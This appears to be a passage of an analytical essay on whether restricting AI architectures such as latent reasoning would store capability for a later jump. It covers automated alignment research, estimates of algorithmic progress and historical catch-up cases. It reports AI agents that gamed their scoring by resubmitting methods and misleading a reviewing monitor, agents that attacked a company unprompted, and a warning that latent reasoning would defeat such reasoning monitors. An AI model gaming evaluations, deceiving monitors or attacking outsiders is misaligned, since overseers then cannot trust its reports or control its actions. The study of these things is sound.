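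Amodei thinks the value of delay has changed since 2023. He writes that slowing down made little sense then because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other uses he has in mind for the time, including interpretability, more testing and better-run operations.

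Wiblin made the same judgement about 2023. If Amodei is also right about 2026, defenders of delay can accept much of Belrose's view, because a month gained now is already a month with strong models. Amodei's main example is from July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked. Researchers can now study behaviour that GPT-4 was too weak to show.

Amodei's estimate of a year or two is a judgement, and he has a commercial interest in a slowdown that also binds his competitors. He wants progress to slow but not stop, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

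Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, replied that a year or two would not be enough. He argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Both views could be right, since an extra year might remove a large share of the risk and still leave far too much.

Lifland also estimates that some measures would gain little time. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which developers could not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. In Lifland's forecasting model, this would put off full automation of AI research by about two months. Delaying a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

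These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that the length of a restriction can be a poor guide to the time it gains. That time depends heavily on what developers can do during the restriction. A three-year restriction on architectures would gain much less than three years, because developers could keep improving approved models.

### What automated researchers can do with the time

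The value of a year of delay also depends on who does the research. According to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, AI systems could help a great deal because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. But even if AI systems did nearly all the work, the amount of time they had would still matter.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much of this work AI systems can already do. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

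Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method and described it in a short paper. A monitoring program, also running on Claude, checked the code. The agent then trained the faulty model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it for the others to build on. The rules forbade agents from copying good behaviour from a stronger model or training on the tests.

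The score for each benchmark, or standard test, was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that scored 90% on two benchmarks and zero on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting one benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

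Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave each up to eight hours. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is inflated by being the best of about 150 attempts.

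In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. However, Sonnet had been optimizing for the same audit that measured its success.

If AI systems can greatly reduce a known fault in two days, a year is far more time than this kind of work needs. But the study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the "well-characterized" added later is an important qualification, because the agents could work only on faults that somebody had already learned to measure. New or very rare faults have no benchmark. Other faults may appear only when a model works independently for days, so an agent can't quickly try hundreds of fixes. Chen and colleagues worry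 that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability. They also didn't test whether the fixes survive extensive further training.

A delay would mainly give researchers time to find faults, build tests for them and check the results. An earlier Anthropic study described designing evaluations as the new bottleneck. Checking may also be slow. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that the mistakes left in automated research will tend to be those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that some solutions may rest on arguments people cannot evaluate. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that each automated run at Arcadia Impact produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and that researchers who read the logs often formed mistaken impressions.

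Critics of delay can use this evidence too. If strong models do safety research quickly, stronger ones may do it faster, and a jump would shorten the period when models could do the most of it. But people would still have to check the work before trusting it, and a more capable AI system would not make them read faster. As long as human checking is the bottleneck, the months before the jump remain valuable.

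### Keeping models of a familiar kind

Any delay gives researchers more time. An architecture restriction also keeps AI models similar to the ones they developed their safety methods for, and the automated study shows why this can matter. After each run, Chen and colleagues used a Claude model to look for cheating in the agents' records, including their written reasoning. It found 39 cases among 1,601. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it had tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals.

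Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's attempts still tend to show up in its reasoning. It warns that this might not be true of future models. If developers switched to latent reasoning, they would lose this check on the systems they hoped would do their safety research.

A restriction on architectures can also steer research in a way that a limit on large training runs may not. A commenter under *Against “argument from overhang risk”* worried that pausing large runs could shift research towards another kind of AI that is harder to align. The commenter also saw a reason for a pause, because further progress might weaken the connection between a language model's thinking and the words it produces. A rule that permits only readable designs addresses both concerns while it holds.

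The drawback is that researchers may learn little about the withheld design, because they will have spent the delay studying another one. The explanation for the poor record of early alignment research, that nobody knew what kind of system to study, would partly apply again. Chen and colleagues tested their fixes on larger models, but a model that reasons in vectors would be a much harder test.

Some of the knowledge would probably still apply. Many benchmarks for deception or harmful requests test what a model does, so researchers could use them on a latent-reasoning model too. They could also rerun the automated search on the new design. The search took days in the study, so developers could replace some outdated fixes quickly if they already knew how to measure the new design's faults.

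Approved models might also do this research after the restriction ended. People could still read the approved models' reasoning, even if they could not read the new models'. In the test with Sonnet 5, a weaker model improved a stronger one, which offers some support for this idea. But the two were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index of AI capabilities, and the gap could be much wider after a large jump.

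A government could reduce the problem by letting safety researchers study small versions of the withheld design during the restriction. But the same experiments would teach developers how to make the design work, which would add to the stock of usable improvements. Researchers could also miss dangers that appear only in large models.

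## How much capability would be stored

The harm from a jump depends partly on how much unused improvement developers have when a restriction ends. That amount depends on how fast algorithms normally improve, how much of that improvement the restriction blocks, and how many of the blocked designs are ready to use. Researchers have made repeated estimates of only the first factor, and those estimates differ widely. *The Closing Window* gives a range of 3- to 60-fold improvement per year, drawn from studies that measured different things.

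### Estimates of the yearly rate

New models usually combine better algorithms with more computing power, so researchers have to separate the two statistically. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Each model had a score for how well it predicted the next word in a standard collection of text. The researchers fitted a formula for the prediction error L:

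L = (p / N^α) × e^(−at) + (q / D^β) × e^(−bt)

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and t is the year. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. The error falls as models and datasets grow. It also falls with t, so a newer model does better than an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of text. The researchers attribute this improvement over time to algorithms.

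They tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that predicted held-out data well. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given score halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the computation needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year (roughly 1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to three. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools this figure with others, including a halving every nine months for image recognition.

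The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or work through hard problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, included the effects of those stages by looking at what finished models can do. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability, which they then related to training compute:

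capability = k × log(training compute) + b

In this formula, k is how much capability increases with extra computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

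This result depends heavily on k. Two of the Llama generations imply yearly gains of four and five times, but the third implies twenty. The researchers doubted the third figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50 times a year.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the author found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by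 the author's judgement gives about 60-fold. The author's overall estimate is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

The lines for individual scores gave annual factors ranging from 2 to about 30,000. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. The critic also objected to including two models that had used a lot of computation for their ability, but withdrew that objection when the author removed them and still got factors of 16 and 44. The two then made fairly similar forecasts for the year to September 2026. The author expected the computation needed to reach a particular score to fall by a factor of about 20, and the critic expected a factor of about 13.

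### Which rate applies to a restriction

MIRI's figure is higher partly because it includes later stages of training and more recent years. It also describes followers, who have advantages that leaders lack. They know that a level of capability is reachable, and they can train a smaller model on a stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation. In MIRI's comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-30B-A3B used roughly a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it.

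If a restriction keeps a design from everyone, developers have no stronger model to copy, so the catch-up rate would exaggerate how much improvement a leading developer had in reserve. The rate is more useful for predicting what happens after release, when one company has shown that the new design works and others try to match it cheaply.

A range of three to six times a year is more suitable for estimating the size of the jump itself, though it is still very uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates near the bottom of this range, with halving times of six to eight months. Their agreement is weak confirmation because they measure different things. One is the pretraining estimate from 2024, another is a guess by Amodei, and the third is based on the falling price of running models.

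### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that algorithms normally improve threefold a year and a restriction lasts three years. Without the restriction, the total gain would be a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If half of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, would have come from designs the restriction excludes, then permitted and excluded designs would each contribute a factor of about 5.2, because 5.2 × 5.2 is about 27. Developers would get the gain from permitted designs during the restriction, and the other factor of 5.2 would be stored.

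More generally, if algorithms improve by a factor g each year, a share s of the gain comes from excluded designs, and the restriction lasts T years, then:

stored factor = g^(s × T)

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Releasing a stored factor of 5.2 would have about the same effect as a year of that growth. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead, the stored factor is 14.7, equivalent to about 20 months of growth in training compute.

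Companies could also agree to give up a known amount of efficiency. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project proposes that the government limit the risk each company may create, and expects such a limit to encourage companies to coordinate on algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. The tenfold figure is only an example, but it shows the size of sacrifice advocates have in mind. A factor of ten equals about 1.4 years of growth in training compute. If the efficient algorithms already existed at the time of the agreement, the whole gain would be stored from the first day.

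| Case | Stored factor | Same effect as growth in training compute over | Same effect as overall progress over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold yearly progress, half excluded for three years | 5.2 | 12 months | 7 months |
| Sixfold yearly progress, half excluded for three years | 14.7 | 20 months | 9 months |
| Agreement on algorithms ten times less efficient | 10 | 17 months | 8 to 10 months |

The last column is shorter because AI normally benefits from more computing power and better algorithms at the same time. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If algorithms improve sixfold, it grows 30-fold. Both figures are above the tenfold yearly growth that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places at the lower end of published estimates, though the paper adds that the true rate may be higher and accelerating.

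Uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress affects the last column less than the others. At 50 times a year, the top of the 2025 range, the stored factor would be about 350, but releasing it would equal only about 13 months of normal progress, because AI would also be advancing much faster without any restriction. Under these assumptions, the release can never equal more than 18 months of normal progress, half the length of the restriction. But each of those months would bring more change if algorithms were improving quickly, so a similar number of months could be much more dangerous.

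If American companies alone agreed to the tenfold loss of efficiency in this example, and Chinese developers used the better algorithms, the United States could lose its whole lead over China. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at about four to eight months in raw capabilities, and a tenfold loss of efficiency is equivalent to losing eight to ten months of normal progress. The lead might shrink less in practice, because the project thinks much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods.

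If a restriction on designs came with limits on computing power, both kinds of overhang would build up, and their effects would multiply. AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities. If both restrictions ended together and a company raised that share to 50%, it would have ten times as much computing power for improving capabilities. Combined with a 5.2-fold gain from stored algorithms, this could raise effective compute 52-fold. The project's warning about overhang mainly concerns international agreements, since a longer pause would leave more unused computing power, which it calls "dry tinder".

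### How much comes from better designs

The assumption that half the gain comes from excluded designs is a guess, and the estimate depends heavily on it. If the share were a tenth, three years of threefold annual progress would store only a 1.4-fold gain, about six weeks of normal progress.

Several sources suggest that the share is small because better data explains much of what people call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI thinks that improvements in data quality may account for most of it. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared gains from newer model recipes with gains from newer data. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to the much more recent OLMo-2 and differed in architecture and training. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to far larger and more carefully filtered collections.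 On a simple reading of the result, which the paper calls naive, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from data, so a restriction on designs would have blocked little of that progress.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They attribute 72% of the gains they could account for between 2012 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change of architecture, the switch from LSTMs to transformers. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. They ran no experiments on the effect of data, so their figure overstates architecture's share of total progress.

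The two results are more compatible than they first appear, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. A study that begins in 2019 therefore misses the largest change in design, the transformer itself, and finds mostly small ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has consisted of long periods of small refinements, interrupted by rare changes of architecture.

If that pattern continues, an average share of one half is misleading for a restriction of a few years. Most such restrictions would block a handful of small improvements and end in a minor jump in capability, but a few would happen to block the next equivalent of the transformer and could end in a very large one.

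There are signs that architecture has started to matter more again. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes most progress to data, but it notes that large companies have recently adopted bigger architectural changes than before, including a more compact form of attention at the Chinese company DeepSeek. A restriction that also covered training methods could block more progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to models trained to reason at length was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though such models cost more to run. A rule against this one method would have stored as much capability as the agreement in the last row of the table.

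### Gains that grow with computing power

The calculations so far leave out scale dependence, which Gundlach and colleagues measured. They define the newer design's advantage as a function f(C). If an older design needs C operations to reach some level of performance, the newer one needs only C / f(C). For a scale-dependent improvement, f(C) grows with C.

Researchers trained small LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and measured how quickly prediction error fell as computation increased. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the curves gave a gap of about 77 times for the larger training runs of 2017, and 352 times at the scale of 2023, around 10²² operations, even for an early version of the transformer.

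The gains from most other improvements did not depend on scale in this way. The researchers reversed four changes that developers had made to the transformer since 2017, and the resulting model improved with scale at nearly the same rate as the modern one. The only other scale-dependent improvement they identified was a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text, which they estimate gave a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. This rule and the switch to transformers together make up 88% of the gains they could account for.

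Their total gain for 2012 to 2023 is a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 a year, compared with 22,000 in the 2024 estimate. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be just a factor of 20. On these figures, the advantage of newer algorithms more than doubled with each tenfold increase in computation.

At fivefold yearly growth, training compute would increase 125-fold over a three-year restriction. If the advantage of a withheld design as important as the transformer grew with scale as quickly as in these estimates, it would increase almost sixfold in that time, even if nobody did any further research on the design. The advantage of an ordinary refinement would barely change.

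The large figures are extrapolations from tiny models. Gundlach and colleagues say their estimates are sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with scale, and that better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gains is more reliable than any particular figure, because it held when the researchers made the difference in rates 25% larger or smaller.

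They also found that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of their network for each word, seem to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, because the comparison is made at ever larger scales. But they have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, so their yearly rate of progress against that baseline is zero. A regulator who applied a historical rate to a restriction could therefore expect a large store where there was almost none. The relevant comparison is between the withheld designs and the best approved ones, at the amount of computation developers will use on release.

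### Whether unused designs would accumulate

Capability would be stored only if people kept finding designs they were not allowed to use at full scale. Evidence suggests that inventing designs takes surprisingly little computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computation each original paper used. The experiments for the first transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

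About half of the improvements would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, or on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Many of them could therefore have been developed under a rule that allowed small experiments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that lets anyone carry out training runs below 10²² operations without approval. All the experiments for the first transformer together used 1/250 of that amount, which helps to explain why the draft also restricts research.

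Small experiments may become less useful. Among improvements that needed substantial computation, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold each year. If that continues to 2028, a typical improvement of this kind will need around 10²⁴ operations. A fixed limit on experiments with unapproved designs would then block more of them each year, so fewer designs would accumulate.

The figures also cover only the experiments in the original papers. They leave out failed attempts and much of the later work that showed which ideas worked in large models, so they are a better guide to what it takes to propose a design than to what it takes to show that it works. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some designs perform worse at small scale but better at large scale. Researchers limited to small experiments would probably discard such designs instead of storing them.

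Stored designs also yield a smaller gain together than their separate gains multiplied would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of changes whose separate gains multiplied to 21.7 times, but all the changes together gave only 7.9 times. Suppose a restriction leaves three designs unused, each of which seems to double efficiency. Multiplying their gains suggests a factor of eight. If the combined gain fell short by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, the real factor would be about four, or about 2.5 if one design failed in large models.

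If a rule allowed large internal experiments, companies might store fewer designs because they would discard the failures, but they could keep the designs that worked well together.

### Slower discovery or redirected effort

A restriction would also change what researchers work on. Companies would have less reason to pay for work on forbidden designs, but their researchers could turn to something else. People who debate limits on computing power disagree about what effect that shift would have.

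One side argues that companies with rapidly growing computing power look mainly for ways to use more of it. If the growth stopped, they would have to work out how to do more with a fixed amount, and might find far more efficient methods they had neglected. Some of these methods might also work well at large scale, so once more computing power became available, AI could be more capable than if the growth had never stopped.

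Sceptics doubt that companies are leaving such methods undiscovered, because finding one would already give a company a large advantage. The argument therefore needs a reason why nobody is looking hard enough. One possible reason is that most ambitious ideas fail, so researchers whose job is to improve the next model will prefer small gains that are likely to work. This is a plausible guess about how laboratories operate, but neither side offers much evidence. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* also considers it plausible that tight caps would push researchers towards methods that need less computation.

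A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* expects scarce computing power to slow the discovery of better algorithms. The commenter argues that most past improvements came from trial and error made possible by cheap computing power, and that without it people would have spent their time on small manual adjustments with no lasting value. Gundlach and colleagues offer some support for this view, because if the important gains depend on scale, limits on computing power may slow their discovery as well as their use.

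These arguments apply only partly to an architecture restriction, because developers would keep gaining computing power. They would have less reason to search for extreme efficiency, and they could still run plenty of trial-and-error experiments. They would probably shift their effort to whatever the rule allowed, such as better data, better training for approved designs, and new designs that barely comply.

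Some permitted improvements could shrink the store by doing the same job as the withheld designs. For example, if developers made readable reasoning much more efficient, they would gain less by switching to latent reasoning. Other improvements, such as better data, would probably work with any design. These would leave the stored factor unchanged but raise the level of capability from which the jump began, which could make the jump more dangerous.

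### What automated research would change

All these estimates come from a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems take over much of it, stored capability could build up faster. Suppose automation doubles the speed of algorithmic research, so that progress is ninefold each year instead of threefold. In the earlier example of a three-year restriction that excludes half the gain, the stored factor would rise from 5.2 to 27, which is equivalent to about two years of growth in training compute.

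Some automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the number of people working at AI laboratories has grown by about 140% a year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Not all of them are researchers, but past progress evidently came with a rapidly growing workforce. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI systems would have to make up for slower hiring before they could speed up progress.

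Automated researchers also need data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow AI systems' acceleration of their own development but not prevent it. The computing power needed for large trials could limit a store of new architectures more than data does.

A government could slow the build-up of unused designs by limiting which models may do the research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing companies to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Such a rule would have little effect if AI were improving slowly. It would have a much larger effect if each new model were a far better researcher than the last, which is also when unused designs would otherwise accumulate fastest.

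## Whether progress catches up after a restriction ends

Withheld architectures make AI more capable only once developers have trained strong models that use them. If that takes a few months, capabilities jump after the restriction ends, but if it takes as long as the original progress would have taken, there is no jump and AI remains less capable than it would have been without the restriction.

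Stein-Perlman's essay for AI Impacts presents these possibilities as two simplified models. He had limits on computing power in mind, but the models also apply to withheld architectures. In the full catch-up model, progress has an underlying curve, and developers return to it when the restriction ends. In the no catch-up model, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a three-year pause leaves AI permanently three years behind where it would have been.

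Suppose better designs normally double AI efficiency every year, and a rule blocks all of them from the start of 2027 to the start of 2030. The table shows efficiency from designs alone, because computing power would grow equally in every case. In the last column, developers recover half the lost doublings during 2030 and then continue at the normal rate.

| Start of year | No restriction | Full catch-up | No catch-up | Half the lost ground recovered |
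|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2030 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2031 | 16 | 16 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 2032 | 32 | 32 | 4 | 11.3 |

If developers catch up fully, efficiency rises sixteenfold in 2030 and the delay disappears. If they recover half the lost progress, efficiency rises nearly sixfold that year and AI stays 18 months behind. If they recover none, efficiency grows at its usual rate in 2030 and the whole delay remains. More catch-up therefore strengthens the case against restrictions, because it makes the jump larger and the lasting delay shorter.

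The same uncertainty affects a company that pauses alone. If it can catch up to where it would have been without the pause, it keeps most of its lead over its rivals. If it has to resume from where it stopped, it loses a month of its lead for every month it pauses.

### Why full catch-up is unlikely

Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies between the two models, though he doesn't know where. He thinks this partly because developers learn by doing, and each very large training run builds on earlier ones. He asks how much weaker a model the size of GPT-4 would have been if somebody had trained it in 2018. The weaker it would have been, the less a developer can achieve with a sudden supply of chips.

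AI progress also makes further progress easier. AI tools speed up research, products bring in revenue, and the promise of better products attracts investment. Researchers want to work with the strongest models, and chatbots produce data on how people use them. A halt interrupts all of this, so developers resume with less money, talent and data than they would otherwise have. Stein-Perlman mentions that frightening capabilities can also slow progress by provoking regulation or making companies more cautious, but he still expects the feedback to favour progress overall.

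An architecture restriction would disrupt AI development much less than a halt would. Companies could keep selling approved models, collecting user data and hiring researchers. Their engineers would still learn to manage larger training runs each year, and would lack experience only with the withheld design. If the withheld designs already exist, catch-up should therefore be more complete than Stein-Perlman expects for a cap on training runs. The no-catch-up model fits undiscovered designs better, because the research would still have to be done after the restriction ends.

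### From a stored design to a stronger model

To beat its approved models, a company that gets permission to use a shelved design after three years would still need a tuned training recipe, software that runs the design efficiently on current chips, suitable data and a full-scale training run. Companies rarely publish how long each of these steps takes, so estimates of the total time are rough.

| Step | Shelved design | Untested design |
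|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | Weeks, to adapt old settings to larger models | Months of increasingly large trials |
| Software for the chips | Weeks, or months if the chips have changed | Months |
| Data | Weeks, because much of it is reusable | Weeks to months |
| Full-scale run and later training | Months | Months |

A training recipe includes choices such as how much a model adjusts to each batch of examples. Settings that work for one model may fail for a larger model or one with a different architecture.

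Even a familiar design can run into software problems when a company changes chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* describes how DeepSeek is adopting Huawei's chips and moving its software away from Nvidia's programming platform. A company that shelves a design for three years may find that its old code was written for chips it no longer uses.

Data may be the easiest part, because a developer can train the new design on text from its own approved models. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from a stronger model. This kind of training, called distillation, could quickly bring a new architecture close to the level of approved models, but going beyond them is harder. AI Under Heaven's *The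 Imitation Trap* says the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly in part because copying can help a developer catch up but rarely helps it get ahead.

The full-scale run is the hardest step to shorten. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Amodei's remarks about Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a gap of two to nine months between training and release, depending on which version he meant. These periods include safety tests and commercial decisions, so a company in a hurry could move faster. However, they exclude most of the time spent on pretraining. The company also needs available chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, allegedly postponed releases because it had lost access to some of the chips it relied on.

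Developers can work on the recipe, software and data at the same time, and can do much of this before the restriction ends if the rule allows research. A shelved design could then produce a stronger model within a few months to a year. An untested design would probably take a year or more, because each larger trial depends on the results of the previous one. Even if progress caught up fully, it would therefore do so through rapid improvement after the restriction ended rather than a sudden jump on the day it ended.

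### Heninger's search for earlier cases

Stein-Perlman doubted that good historical parallels existed. In 2023, Heninger looked for cases in which something outside a technology, such as a war or a law, stopped its progress while an important input kept improving. If overhang occurred, a graph of the technology's progress would show steady growth, a flat stretch and then a burst of growth back to the old trend.

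He went through 21 case studies of sudden technological progress and a database of 135 entries, most of them on cost and production. This gave him several hundred graphs. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and major progress resumed only in 1963, with the first jet-powered record. The Second World War had diverted industry to other work, but it had also produced the jet engine, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. Progress was very rapid for two years after the 1963 record, but speeds did not quite return to the pre-war trend before progress paused again.

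The graph for optical cables looked even more like overhang, but the pause had a technical cause. Engineers had to make three changes at once before the fourth generation of cables worked, whereas most earlier generations had needed only one. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts as new designs replaced old ones. Heninger excluded both technologies because no outside force had held them back.

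Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, looked like a promising case to study because industrial methods kept improving during the ban. But Heninger could not find comparable figures for the cost of drinks before and after. Consumption was lower after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

A reader suggested the United States navy as a possible example. A treaty limited warship construction between the world wars, while aircraft became far better. Heninger found a pattern resembling overhang in the total tonnage of the American navy, and perhaps the Italian navy, but not in that of the other great powers. A naval writer convinced him that the data were unreliable, with some values apparently wrong by a factor of ten. One commenter replied that only aircraft carriers mattered, and calculated that the American carrier fleet grew more than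 eightfold during the Second World War, counting each small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one. But heavy wartime spending on ships is an obvious alternative explanation for that growth.

Heninger concluded that catch-up growth after an outside pause is at least uncommon. He expected AI progress to resume at a similar or slower rate, though he still considered overhang plausible enough to worry about. He argued that a ban can drive away investors and skilled people, and that manufacturers may improve an input more slowly after losing a major customer. He also doubted that governments would fully lift a ban.

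### Stored inputs and stored designs

Several readers were unconvinced, and one thought all the examples looked like good cases of overhang. Another argued that outside pauses are very rare, so their absence from the record is weak evidence of what would follow one. This objection has some force, because most of the several hundred graphs contain no outside pause. Heninger saw many pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but he doesn't say how many had an outside cause. A third reader pointed out that capable AI might help researchers get past the next obstacle, whereas faster planes don't help engineers invent the next ones.

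The examples are also better analogies for a stored input than for a stored design. Air forces and airlines used jet engines for years before anyone put one in a record-breaking car, so the car builders got a working product. Navies had aircraft that pilots had flown and manufacturers had repeatedly improved. A forbidden AI architecture would usually have no such users. Even with a mature engine available, the first jet-powered record came about five years after the Boeing 707 arrived, though few people were trying and they had little money.

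Nuclear power may be a closer parallel. Heninger used it to show that people don't usually expect full catch-up. Advocates of looser rules hope that construction could become about ten times cheaper, not the million times cheaper that the trend of the 1960s would imply. One reader replied that the industry has a "design overhang", because engineers have developed several generations of better reactors that companies have mostly not built. The reader expected that if governments relaxed the rules, the industry would grow slowly while it rebuilt its workforce and factories, then faster. But nobody has yet observed such a recovery. An architecture restriction would leave the AI industry's workforce and data centres in place, so AI developers should be able to recover faster than the nuclear industry.

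Another reader suggested studying what happened when important patents expired, which Heninger's survey doesn't cover. Patents are a useful comparison to an architecture restriction because they make a design public while limiting who may use it until a known date. The main difference is that a patent's owner can use the design throughout, so competitors usually start with a design that already works.

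### How much faster followers move

Chinese AI companies show how quickly developers can catch up once someone else has proved that a method works. In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that these companies were about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American advances.

The smaller figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models had trailed the leading American ones by about seven months on average. For the larger one, ChinaTalk relied on the research group IFP, which started from the difference in computing power. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. IFP calculated from past growth in capabilities with computation that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated, based partly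 on DeepSeek's experiments, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

The calculation seems reasonable as a rough guide. A factor of 16 in 13 months equals about 13-fold growth a year, close to the rates of growth in effective compute discussed earlier. Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 also gives a lag near Epoch AI's figure. However, Epoch AI compares public release dates, and American companies often keep their best models internal for months. ChinaTalk's author would add about two months to the American lead for this reason, which would weaken the match.

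The author suspects that following is worth more than 6.5 months, because it includes more than distillation. A company that waits can also buy training data more cheaply, learn which efficiency improvements work and hear about promising techniques. The author doubts the competing argument that Chinese companies make up for scarce chips with better algorithms of their own, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments.

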